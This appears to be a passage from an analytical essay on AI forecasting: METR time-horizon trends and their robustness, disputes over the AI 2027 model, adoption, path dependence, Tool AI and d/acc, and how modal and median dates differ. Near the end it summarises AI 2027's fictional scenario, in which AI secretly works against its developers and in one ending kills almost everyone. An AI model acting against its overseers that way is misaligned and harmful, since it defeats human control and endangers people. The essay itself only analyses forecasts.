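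That 30% figure describes models from early 2025 and earlier, so it is weak evidence of what current models can do. The argument about realism has held up better. METR itself found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tasks in METR's November update that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

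METR's main answer to complaints about the human times is that a forecast needs the slope of the trend, which stays accurate despite errors that would make any single measurement useless. If every task really took half as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon would fall by half, but the doubling time would stay the same. The tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even fairly large errors have little effect on the slope.

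An independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports this. It carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons themselves were far less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%.

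METR's March review found that the estimate for Opus 4.6 also depends on the shape of the curve, sometimes in odd ways. The model occasionally failed tasks that take people only a few minutes. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on such tasks, so these failures make the fit shallower and stretch its far end towards longer tasks. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as passed, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were strictly better, and its 80% horizon almost doubled. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the 50% horizon to about 7 hours. Most reasonable alternatives gave a lower 50% horizon than the published one but stayed within its very wide interval.

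An error that grows with task length would matter more, because it would bend the curve. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. If those estimates are twice as long as they should be, the newest models' time horizons could be overstated by up to a factor of two, while older models' horizons would hardly change because those models fail the long tasks anyway. The January note acknowledges that such an error could have led METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises a similar problem, that METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, and the public data cannot rule this out. The evidence is therefore strong that horizons have grown exponentially for years, but weaker on the exact size of the recent acceleration.

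The slope on METR's tasks could also differ from the slope on ordinary work. Naam estimates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons projected from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. A constant gap of that size would only delay a forecast, since seven doublings, or about two years at the current pace, would make up even a hundredfold difference. But Naam thinks the gap is widening.

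OpenAI's figures allow a rough check of whether the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate. Besides the rates for two-to-four-hour tasks, OpenAI reported that success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. Fitting METR's formula to the middle of each band gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The slope β falls from 1.0 to about 0.66 over the same period, so the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Each month's fit uses only two points, so the estimates are imprecise, and both 80% figures lie outside the range of the data. Still, METR says that its 50% and 80% trends are very similar, and at OpenAI they may not be. If they aren't, a forecaster would reach quite different dates for an assistant that is right half the time and one reliable enough to work mostly unsupervised.

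### Several futures from one past

Even with a perfect record of past horizons, a forecaster would have to choose a curve. Suppose the best model today has a horizon of 40 hours. The table compares exponential growth of ten times a year, a curve that levels off at 400 hours, and a curve on which the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Curve | One year ago | Today | In one year | In two years |
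|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling off | 4.4 hours | 40 hours | 210 hours | 370 hours |
| Exponential | 4 hours | 40 hours | 400 hours | 4,000 hours |
| Faster than exponential | 6 hours | 40 hours | 580 hours | 55,000 hours |

The three curves differ by at most two hours for last year. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from under 2 hours to over 20, so no measurement from that time could tell the curves apart. For two years from now, they predict horizons of about nine working weeks, two working years and 27 working years.

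A longer record helps somewhat. METR found that an exponential fitted the models of 2019 to early 2025 much better than either a straight line or a hyperbola, which is a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. METR did not try to fit a curve that flattens, because growth has not slowed. The early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential, so small changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason to leave a flattening curve off a graph of past data, but it is not evidence that there is no ceiling.

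Since then the doubling time has shortened, which could mean several things. A new, faster trend may have replaced the old one. The curve may be bending upwards and continue to do so. Or the speed-up may be temporary, as *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* suggests. It attributes the fast pace to companies rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. It predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once that stage takes up a large share of computing budgets and can no longer grow so much faster than the rest. METR's November figure shows no slowdown so far, but a few weeks of 2026 and all of 2027 remain.

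To choose between these readings, forecasters need to know why progress sped up. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, and ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, growth could stay faster than exponential. But METR was very unsure of the 80%, and Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of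 the acceleration. Acceleration that depends on spending would end when funding runs short.

### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a long examination of the calculations behind *AI 2027*. One of its main targets was a curve of the kind in the last row of the table, on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, then all the doublings together take

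T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling time, which is 45 months if the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Dividing today's horizon by a thousand would add ten doublings, but the series would still end after 45 months. The forecast barely changes if today's AI is assumed to be much weaker, so it depends mainly on the 10%, and titotal thought the authors had given little justification for that figure. He also objected that the curve fitted METR's earlier data poorly and that the code did not do everything in its written description. He drew several curves through METR's points that gave very different forecasts, to show how little the data constrained the forecast.

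Eli Lifland, who had built the model with Nikola Jurkovic, accepted in his reply that the model's description did not match its code in places, and that a graph the team had circulated did not show the model's actual curve. The team corrected the model and later replaced it. Lifland still defended faster-than-exponential growth. He argued that an AI that could do anything a person can do, however long it took, would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. Longer tasks may also require fewer and fewer new skills. Someone who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, but it is less obvious that someone who can do a one-minute task can do a two-minute one.

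In its January note, METR calls the argument from infinite horizons a good one. But the argument implies only that the curve must bend upwards at some point before AGI, not when or how sharply. According to the note, changing a single setting in the AI Futures Project's newer model, which controls how much harder or easier each successive doubling becomes, can move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. So titotal was right that the shape of the curve in these forecasts comes mostly from the forecaster's judgement, and that METR's data do little to constrain it.

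They also disagreed about what such a model is for. titotal did not mind people using rough models to explore ideas, but he objected to them treating the models as rigorous research and basing important life decisions on them. The AI Futures Project holds that people have to plan on some estimate, and that they can at least inspect and correct an explicit one. titotal's critique is an example, because he could not have found the 10% assumption in a forecast that rested on intuition.

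### Capability, deployment and social effect

People often use one curve to describe capability, deployment and social effect, but Sarma and colleagues date each separately. Each has its own units and may have its own shape, so capability could rise steeply while employment stays flat.

Todd (2026) collected forecasts of AI's test scores, use at work, and economic effects in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Scores on hard mathematics and programming tests rose far faster than most forecasters had expected. AI assisted 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, somewhat more than the 4% most had expected. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

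Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists then at Princeton, built a general theory on this distinction in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They separate the invention of new AI methods from the development of useful products and from adoption, and argue that the later stages can go only as fast as people, organisations and laws change. Electric motors, for example, brought factory owners little benefit for decades, until the owners rebuilt their factories around them. In areas such as medicine, where mistakes can do serious harm, they expect safety requirements to slow adoption further. They therefore expect AI's economic effects to unfold over decades, even if the methods improve quickly.

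Evidence from 2026 supports part of this view. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees on real tasks from its own work, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index. Faster, Please! argued that a record time horizon would not by itself persuade American companies to hand work over to AI. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the weak results on METR's open-ended tasks did not surprise him, and he welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations.

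The AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that AI is already spreading faster than earlier technologies, partly because a doctor or lawyer can open a chatbot without waiting for an employer to reorganise. More importantly, it argued that the decisive deployment would take place inside the AI companies, which can give a new model to their own researchers at once, with no customers to persuade and few regulations to satisfy. If this speeds up research enough, the companies could develop vastly more capable systems before the rest of the economy has adapted to the previous ones. Unlike electric motors, these systems could then do much of the work of adaptation themselves.

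So the historical analogy is strongest for hospitals and factories and weakest for AI laboratories. The evidence from the laboratories is mixed. Anthropic's doubled pace supports the AI Futures Project, but Anthropic's staff told METR that they mainly use AI as an assistant and that its fully autonomous contributions are still small. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same amount. Bottlenecks like those Narayanan and Kapoor describe evidently exist in laboratories too, though they may not last as long there.

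The two groups later wrote an essay together on their common ground. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a strong form of AGI, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. They therefore disagree mainly about whether such a system is close and how quickly it would escape the usual limits on adoption. Extending the time-horizon graph cannot settle the second question, because the graph contains no data on adoption.

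### The recent record of forecasters

Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected too little, so the points above don't mean that forecasters would have done better by distrusting the curve. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting geopolitical events, were among the furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected too little. The leaders of AI companies were the main group to expect too much, but only modestly. Anyone who took what those leaders predicted for the next six months and allowed six to 18 months for it would have done quite well.

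Some of the errors were very large. Todd was more optimistic than most, but in August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and a model reached that length in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

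Todd attributes his errors largely to caution about the trend. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, but the fast trend continued. He also did not fully appreciate that on a logistic curve a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so low scores seemed further from high ones than they were.

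A METR researcher did much the same in January 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* explains that the long-run trend implied a 50% horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Allowing for a possible speed-up raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by November the best models were at about a working week, close to that 40-hour mark. Extending the trend since 2019 was therefore also too cautious. Extending the most recent trend, without expecting it to revert to the old one, worked.

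That rule has been tested little more than once, because all these forecasts cover the same 18 months of unusually fast progress, and if one was too low, the others probably were too. The rule would fail badly at the first real slowdown. The largest misses were also in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Still, a sceptic who predicted a slowdown in early 2025 was wrong on nearly every measure of capability, and anyone who predicts one now should be able to name its cause.

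## Whether AI development has more than one route

Someone could predict exactly how fast time horizons will grow without knowing what kinds of AI companies will build, who will control them or what people will use them for. Time horizons measure the pace of development, while these other questions concern its direction. If two health services adopted AI equally fast, a chart of adoption would look the same for both, even if one gave its doctors a diagnostic assistant and the other had an autonomous agent run first appointments.

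Andy Stirling thinks policymakers neglect the direction of technology in general. In *Direction, Distribution and Diversity! Pluralising Progress in Innovation, Sustainability and Development*, he says they rarely ask "which way?", "who says?" and "why?" He complains that they treat anyone who objects to a particular direction as an opponent of technology, which leaves little room for people who want different technology instead of less of it. He argues that the choice matters because a society can't follow every feasible route, and the routes it takes can crowd out others. Stirling (2014) adds that regulators often ask only whether a product's direct risks are tolerable, and often ask this too late to change much.

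Stirling's remedy, which he calls pluralising progress, is to maintain a variety of routes so that a society depends less on any one of them. The drawback is that each route gets less money and fewer researchers. Whether this is worthwhile for AI depends partly on whether early choices rule out alternatives.

### How early adoption can decide the winner

Path dependence is the tendency of early choices to make some later developments easier and others harder. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur explained one cause with a simple model of two technologies with increasing returns, meaning that each becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for example because experience leads to better designs. A technology can also become more valuable because others use it too. As the economic history entry *Path Dependence* points out, a railway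 gains more from a track gauge that connecting railways also use.

In the model, two equally common types of buyer arrive in random order, and each buys once. The numbers here are invented.

| Type of buyer | Value of technology A | Value of technology B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | 10 + 2 for each earlier buyer of A | 5 + 2 for each earlier buyer of B |
| Prefers B | 5 + 2 for each earlier buyer of A | 10 + 2 for each earlier buyer of B |

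At first, everyone buys their own favourite. If A happens to get three buyers ahead, its lead is worth 6 points, which outweighs the 5-point preference for B, so from then on even people who prefer B buy A. Each technology starts with a 50% chance of winning. If the first buyer happens to prefer A, A's chance rises to 67%, and a lead of two raises it to 83%. On average, the outcome is settled after nine buyers. An observer who knew everything about the buyers' tastes and the two technologies, but not the order of arrival, could predict that one technology would take the market but not which one.

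Early luck stops mattering if returns diminish, as they do for hydroelectric power when the good dam sites run out. If each earlier buyer subtracts 2 points instead of adding them, A becomes unattractive even to people who prefer it once it leads by three. Its lead then shrinks, and the two technologies end up with about half the market each, regardless of who bought first.

With increasing returns, the worse technology can win even when every buyer chooses sensibly. Suppose all buyers have the same tastes, A starts at 10 points and gains 1 with each buyer, and B starts at 8 and gains 3. The first buyer picks A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and so on. After ten buyers, A is worth 20 to the next one and B is still worth 8, although B would be worth 38 if those ten people had bought it instead. A small subsidy for B would change no one's choice, and one large enough to close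 the 12-point gap would drive out A.

Arthur suggests that something like this may have happened with cars. Petrol engines gained their decisive lead between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam engines, and large manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to them. A NASA study in 1970 concluded that a steam engine for cars could weigh about the same as a conventional one and cost no more in fuel. So petrol's victory doesn't show that it was the better technology.

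Not everyone finds such stories convincing. An encyclopedia-style entry on FindLaw says that lock-in, in the sense that matters to economists, requires a better alternative that exists, is known, and would not be expensive to switch to. The steam car does not meet that standard, because the case for it rests on an engineering estimate and not on a car that anyone could buy. Arthur also accepts that many technologies share a market, and that two technologies with increasing returns can do so if further adoption stops bringing benefits. AI has plausible sources of increasing returns, since revenue from today's models pays for the next ones and engineers become expert in the methods they use most. But nobody has measured how large these effects are compared with the differences in merit between methods.

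### Four premises

The case against assuming a single route for AI rests on four premises:

1. Developers could have taken, or could still take, other technically feasible routes.
2. Those routes would differ in ways that people care about.
3. The present route won partly by chance.
4. Forecasts that show only speed leave out the choice between routes.

The case for more than one route depends less on the claim about chance than it seems to. Even if large language models came to dominate entirely on merit, developers could still choose now between making them more autonomous and keeping them under closer human direction. The claim still matters because, if chance played no part, the success of the present route would be good evidence that the alternatives were worse.

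It is easiest to show that systems narrower or less autonomous than the best current ones are feasible, because such systems already exist. It is much harder to show this for a rival route to general ability. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) reviews definitions of AGI that point developers towards different systems. OpenAI's charter refers to outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", while the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Fletcher and Khan argue that a company's definition influences what others measure and what the company works on. That may be true, but setting a different target does not show that anyone can reach it by different means, and a future language model might meet Chollet's definition too.

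Whether other routes would differ in ways that matter depends on how freely developers can choose their designs. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, doubts many claims about alternative routes but accepts that design choices can have lasting effects. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he mentioned the straight boulevards of Paris, which made it easier for cavalry to reach riots, and the recommendation algorithms that influence how people argue online. However, he argues that competition often removes the freedom to choose.

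### Competition and technological determinism

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) distinguishes two versions of technological determinism. In the strong version, technology develops by its own internal logic and determines how society changes. In the weaker version, society also influences technology, but technical momentum matters more. A common reply is that technology only creates options, and people decide whether to take them.

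Dafoe, who wrote his doctoral thesis on determinism and later led frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, thinks this reply leaves out competition. He told 80,000 Hours that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". If one group gains an advantage from a new technology, the others must eventually adopt it or lose resources to that group, even if all of them would have preferred to do without it. He points to trends that seem to persist whatever individuals want. The number of transistors on a chip grew so steadily that people could predict it years ahead, and the growth of AI models now looks similarly predictable. After the Second World War, the economies of Germany and Japan returned to their pre-war trajectories in less than a decade.

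Many sociologists and historians of technology reject determinism because their detailed studies show inventors with competing visions, detours and dead ends. Dafoe thinks these studies explain particular decisions well but are poorly suited to explaining large-scale trends. He also thinks many claims of path dependence are overstated. Some critics say that talk of AGI's arrival deprives citizens of a choice, but Dafoe argues that people who want to influence history need to know where the system will resist them, or they will waste their effort.

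Applied to AI, the argument is that a company or country that built only limited tools would fall behind rivals that built more capable and autonomous systems. There is better evidence that such competition affects the pace of technological change than that it affects the direction. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that competition between states makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of new technology, because they fear attack or coercion. This supports Dafoe's view of why states hurry, but it does not show that rivals end up with the same designs.

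Competition is also compatible with path dependence. In the example where B would have become the better technology, every buyer picked the option that was best at the time, as a company under competitive pressure must. Competition can therefore push everyone onto one route while a small early advantage determines which one. For AI, much depends on how far a rival method would trail at first and how long its backers could afford to wait for it to catch up. Competition tends to eliminate methods that are slightly behind today but would overtake the leader with investment.

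Jedlička makes a different objection to determinism. He criticises two scenarios in which people gradually lose power to AI for including only feedback loops that make things worse. He thinks organised opposition, differences between political regimes and people's interpretations of AI could redirect or reverse the trend. He describes his historical analogies as mainly heuristic, so they show how AI's future could branch but not how likely this is. Dafoe would probably reply that opposition in one country only causes a delay if its rivals carry on developing AI. That reply is weaker if the main rivals all restrain themselves, which is why international agreements matter so much to proposals for a different route.

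### Evidence of narrowing and chance

*A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) provides the most direct evidence of concentration. It analysed the subjects of AI papers in a large preprint database and found that thematic diversity had stagnated in the preceding years. Research involving companies tended to be less diverse than academic research and more influential, as measured by citations and collaborations. Company researchers specialised in deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power. They did less work on other AI methods, the social and ethical implications of AI, and applications in fields such as health.

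The study came out two years before ChatGPT, so it doesn't cover how research changed once large language models became commercially important. Its results also fit either account of why deep learning won, because researchers would crowd into it whether it had gained a lucky lead or worked better than anything else. To show that chance played a part, we would need an event that helped deep learning for reasons unrelated to its merits.

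The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Her main example is neural networks, which researchers had worked on for decades before they took off in the early 2010s, helped by graphics chips originally developed for video games. Hooker also warns that as chips become more specialised, ideas that run badly on them become more expensive to pursue. This would be a source of increasing returns like those in Arthur's model.

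The history of graphics chips is good evidence that chance affected when deep learning succeeded, but weaker evidence that chance affected whether it did, because nobody knows which method would have won if the video game industry had needed a different kind of chip. The ability to use cheap, parallel computing well is also a real advantage, and any method that lacked it might have lost eventually.

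Fletcher and Khan look for such turning points in the history of today's generative AI. They ask which decisions acted as "leverage nodes", where a small change had large effects later, and which dead ends reveal alternatives that never became dominant. They also compare three kinds of development: proprietary frontier models, open-weight models, and models built for a particular field or country. These may differ a lot in who controls the system, but they can all use the same underlying method, so the existence of all three does not show that AI has several technical routes.

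Fletcher and Khan set out to avoid assuming that the current situation was inevitable. This is a sensible precaution for historians, but it does not show that events could have gone differently. They discuss "pathways not followed" under the heading "Speculations", and anyone writing on the subject can currently only speculate. There is reasonably good evidence that AI research has concentrated on one approach, but little evidence that it could have concentrated on an equally powerful one.

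### Tool AI

People who want AI to take a different route have had to describe one that does not yet exist. Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* describes two, in scenarios that Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote after interviews with experts. The institute chose these futures because people often mentioned them but rarely worked them out in detail.

In the Tool AI scenario, developers build powerful but controllable systems, often narrow in scope, with limited ability to pursue goals on their own. The scenario explores whether such systems could deliver many of the benefits people hope to get from AGI. Keep the Future Human, an essay that argues for the same approach, makes the stronger claim that Tool AI could provide almost everything humanity wants from AGI. Tool AI would still transform the economy. In the scenario, public funds own shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated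 factories, and they pay dividends to citizens.

Whether this is a separate route depends on what counts as a tool. It would be fully separate if developers stopped building general agents and instead built specialized systems for designing drugs, forecasting weather and checking engineering plans. They would train different models on different data, and the resulting capabilities would be high in some fields and low in most others.

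If developers kept training general models and only restricted what the models could do without permission, Tool AI would be a different use of the same systems. A language model that answers a scientist's questions can usually also work as an agent once someone connects it to other software and lets it act repeatedly. The restriction would greatly affect daily life, but a company could lift it quickly, and a forecast of the underlying capability would change little.

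Tool AI seems to have more support as a temporary measure than as a final destination, though the evidence comes from two small, unrepresentative samples. Nearly every expert interviewed for the scenario preferred a Tool AI future, at least for the near term. In the comments on Foresight Institute's launch post, the post's author explained that people saw Tool AI as a great solution "but mostly interim", which would let society prepare before developing AGI later. A commenter on the same post had run a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum in which only one of 39 votes went to banning AI agents. That option implied a permanent ban, so the result does not contradict the interviews.

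Competition is a serious problem for all three versions. A company that needs a person to approve each step will usually be slower than one whose agents work unsupervised, as OpenAI's agents already do on many short research tasks. *Keep the Future Human* replies that a country would strengthen its national security by turning away from AGI. This makes sense if nobody can reliably control AGI, because a weapon that can't be controlled gives its owner little advantage. But if governments come to believe they could control it, they will again feel pressure to build it. Whether Tool AI is viable therefore depends heavily on how hard AGI would be to control, and on whether rival governments agree about that.

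### Decentralised defensive development

The institute's other scenario is about d/acc, short for decentralised, democratic, defensive and differential acceleration. "Differential" means speeding up some technologies more than others, in this case those that protect people or help them coordinate. In the scenario, many groups drive progress from the bottom up, relying on infrastructure that preserves privacy. For example, local solar and battery systems earn money by selling services to the electricity grid and keep the power on when it fails. Container farms and seed cooperatives supplement large-scale agriculture, and AI software balances energy demand between the grid, community batteries and electric cars.

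Unlike Tool AI, d/acc is hard to describe as a delay, because its supporters want faster progress in the areas they favour. Much of it uses the same systems for different purposes. The software that balances energy demand could run on a model from one of today's leading companies without changing that model's score on a capability index. Some of what the scenario describes, such as batteries and seed cooperatives, isn't AI.

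The proposal comes closer to being a separate route where it changes how people develop AI. Many small groups that share data without revealing it, and train models for local needs, would build different systems from a few companies with enormous data centres. This is also the part of the proposal that the benefits of scale could weaken most. If the best models need computing power that only a few organisations can afford, small groups will have to use those organisations' models or accept weaker ones. This disadvantage matters less if smaller models are good enough for most defensive work.

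The scenario also has practical problems. The commenter on the launch post objected that batteries that can store several days of power are still prohibitively expensive, and that farming in containers under artificial light is inefficient. The scenario acknowledges that rich communities could afford robust backup systems while poorer ones remained vulnerable. These problems cast doubt on particular projects more than on the general idea of favouring defensive technology.

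Tool AI limits what kind of AI developers build, while d/acc concerns who builds technology and what it protects, so a government could adopt parts of both. Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025), an interview with Erkers, who co-wrote the scenarios, discusses combining the two approaches as an alternative to what it calls the default race towards AGI.

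### What a forecast of speed leaves out

A forecaster can reasonably reply that a forecast of when AI will reach a milestone does not have to discuss every other future. The omission is harmless if competition makes the present route nearly certain, or if every route leads to the same outcome, as the science fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge believed. In 1983 Vinge declared a technological "singularity" inevitable. He conceded that the technical processes leading to it were unpredictable, but he considered them unimportant.

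That reply works for someone who only wants to know when AI will reach a certain level of ability, but not for a government deciding what research to fund, because two routes could reach the same level in the same year and leave very different people in control. It helps to state the conditions behind a forecast, but most of those stated concern speed. Readers of the AI Futures Project's forecasts, which assume the fastest feasible development, learn that slowing down is possible but not whether anyone could build a different kind of AI.

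Forecasters can include direction in their forecasts. The Foresight Institute worked with Metaculus to write forecasting questions about important milestones in each of its two scenarios, and these stay open until 2030. A chart of such milestones next to the usual capability curve would show whether the world is moving along either route. The chart might also affect events, since *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) found that expectations about what others will adopt can make lock-in worse.

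### Beliefs about how technology changes

People who accept the same facts about current AI still disagree about whether its development has one route or several. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes about AI's future rest mainly on differing views of technological change, and less on technical disagreement. They distinguish "transformationalists", who expect AGI to transform society, from "skeptics", who doubt it. Strong transformationalists consider the change inevitable, and weak ones consider it likely. Weak skeptics think long-range prediction is worthwhile but expect slower growth, while strong skeptics think such predictions are meaningless or not worth prioritising.

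Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement to three questions: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and we could recognise it, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether innovations will outpace the bottlenecks that hold progress back. If bottlenecks grow faster than innovations, progress stagnates. If the two grow at the same rate, it stays steady. If innovations grow faster, each one makes the next easier and progress accelerates.

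The dispute between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis shows how much depends on such assumptions. Kurzweil argues that each technology eventually levels off but a new one takes over, so overall progress stays exponential. Modis thinks that anything subject to competition meets natural limits, and that Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-shaped curve for an exponential. Modis's assumption can also mislead. In 2005 he fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, but it is now around 92% in the United States.

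This analysis fits some disagreements between AI forecasters well, such as the one between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil. But Fisher and Severini reached their conclusion by interpreting prominent authors, not by measuring what forecasters believe, so their analysis can't establish how much of the disagreement is philosophical. They also go too far in treating the three questions as beyond scientific proof. People on both sides make predictions about the next year or two, which anyone can check, as well as untestable ones about the whole of history.

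Their three worlds also differ only in pace. Two people could agree that innovations will outrun bottlenecks for the rest of the century and still disagree about whether to focus on autonomous agents, scientific tools or local power grids.

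## How a range of dates becomes a single year

Most people encounter an AI forecast as a single year. The forecaster may have spread probability over decades, but a headline or a casual answer usually gives only one date. The choice of date can make the same forecast look years earlier or later.

### One forecast, two dates

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone these chances of arriving, with the last 43% spread thinly over many years:

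| Year | Chance of arriving that year | Chance of arriving by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 12% | 47% |
| 2030 | 10% | 57% |
| Later | 43% | 100% |

The modal, or most likely, year is 2027. The median date, when the cumulative probability passes 50%, is around April 2030. If the forecaster gives a reporter the mode one January and the median the next, the reporter will see an apparent delay of about three years, even though the forecast hasn't changed.

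New information can also move one date without the other. Moving 3 points from 2027 to 2028 makes 2028 the modal year, by 18% to 17%, but doesn't change the median. Moving all of 2030's probability to later years pushes the median past 2030 but leaves the mode at 2027. If 2027 ends without the milestone and the forecaster learns nothing else, the probability of each later year grows by a quarter, to 19% for 2028, 15% for 2029 and 12.5% for 2030. The mode then moves to 2028 and the median moves past 2030, even though the forecaster always thought there was an 80% chance that 2027 would pass without the milestone.

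The useful date depends on the decision. Someone offered an even-money bet needs the median, because a bet on arrival by the end of 2027 would lose four times in five, while one on arrival by the end of 2030 would win slightly more often than not. An official who needs two years to prepare might need neither date, only the 35% chance of arrival by the end of 2028.

### What the authors of *AI 2027* believed

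The best-documented confusion between the two dates concerns *AI 2027*. In its story, AI agents improve through 2025 and 2026 and start speeding up AI research. In early 2027 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, comes close to automating all its coding, and China steals its best model. AI systems then take over the research that produces their successors, a feedback loop known as an intelligence explosion. By December 2027 they are superintelligent, meaning far better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

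OpenBrain's staff find signs that their AI is working against them, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they race on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other they switch to a safer design and people survive, though a small group may hold enormous power. Eli Lifland told AXRP that the team wrote two endings partly because they worried a single ending would make them look more certain than they were.

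Lifland wrote the first draft of the scenario in early 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028, largely because of modelling by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic. When the scenario came out that April, Lifland's own median was 2031. Two versions of the team's model gave 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, an earlier milestone than AGI, but Lifland put that milestone at 2030 because he suspected the model left things out.

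The story was already faster than its authors' medians when they published it. The team had chosen 2027 when it was Kokotajlo's median, but his median had since moved later. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, asked in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* whether the team really thought things would move this fast, and answered "Sort of no". He explained that they had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year, and because it "would be annoying to change". In the discussion around *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a response to titotal's criticism of the model, one author similarly said that by the time the median moved, it was too late to rewrite everything to happen a year later.

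Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an 80th percentile fast one, meaning he saw roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly. In the invented forecast above, 2027 is likewise the most likely year and also accounts for the fastest fifth of the possibilities. A reader who hears only "most likely" could easily miss that 2027 is also an extreme, optimistic or alarming depending on their view of AI.

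The authors disclosed this in a front-page footnote, which said that their median dates were somewhat later than the story's and that the story showed "something like our mode". Soon after the launch they also took bets, staking $100 at even odds on a superhuman coder arriving by the end of 2028. Such a bet makes sense only for someone who thinks that outcome is at least as likely as not.

### Why a most-likely story leaves out delays

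Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time, basing each period on what they had already written. A writer who picks the most likely next event at every step will tend to produce a story with no major delays.

A reader called Yitzi responded to the scenario with an alternative in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. The AI Futures Project agreed that this could happen and gave such shocks as part of the reason why its median was later than its mode. It supposed, for illustration, that a crash, a war and serious unrest each had a 30% chance. Each is then more likely not to happen, so none of them makes it into the story. But if the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is

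0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343

which leaves a 66% chance of at least one.

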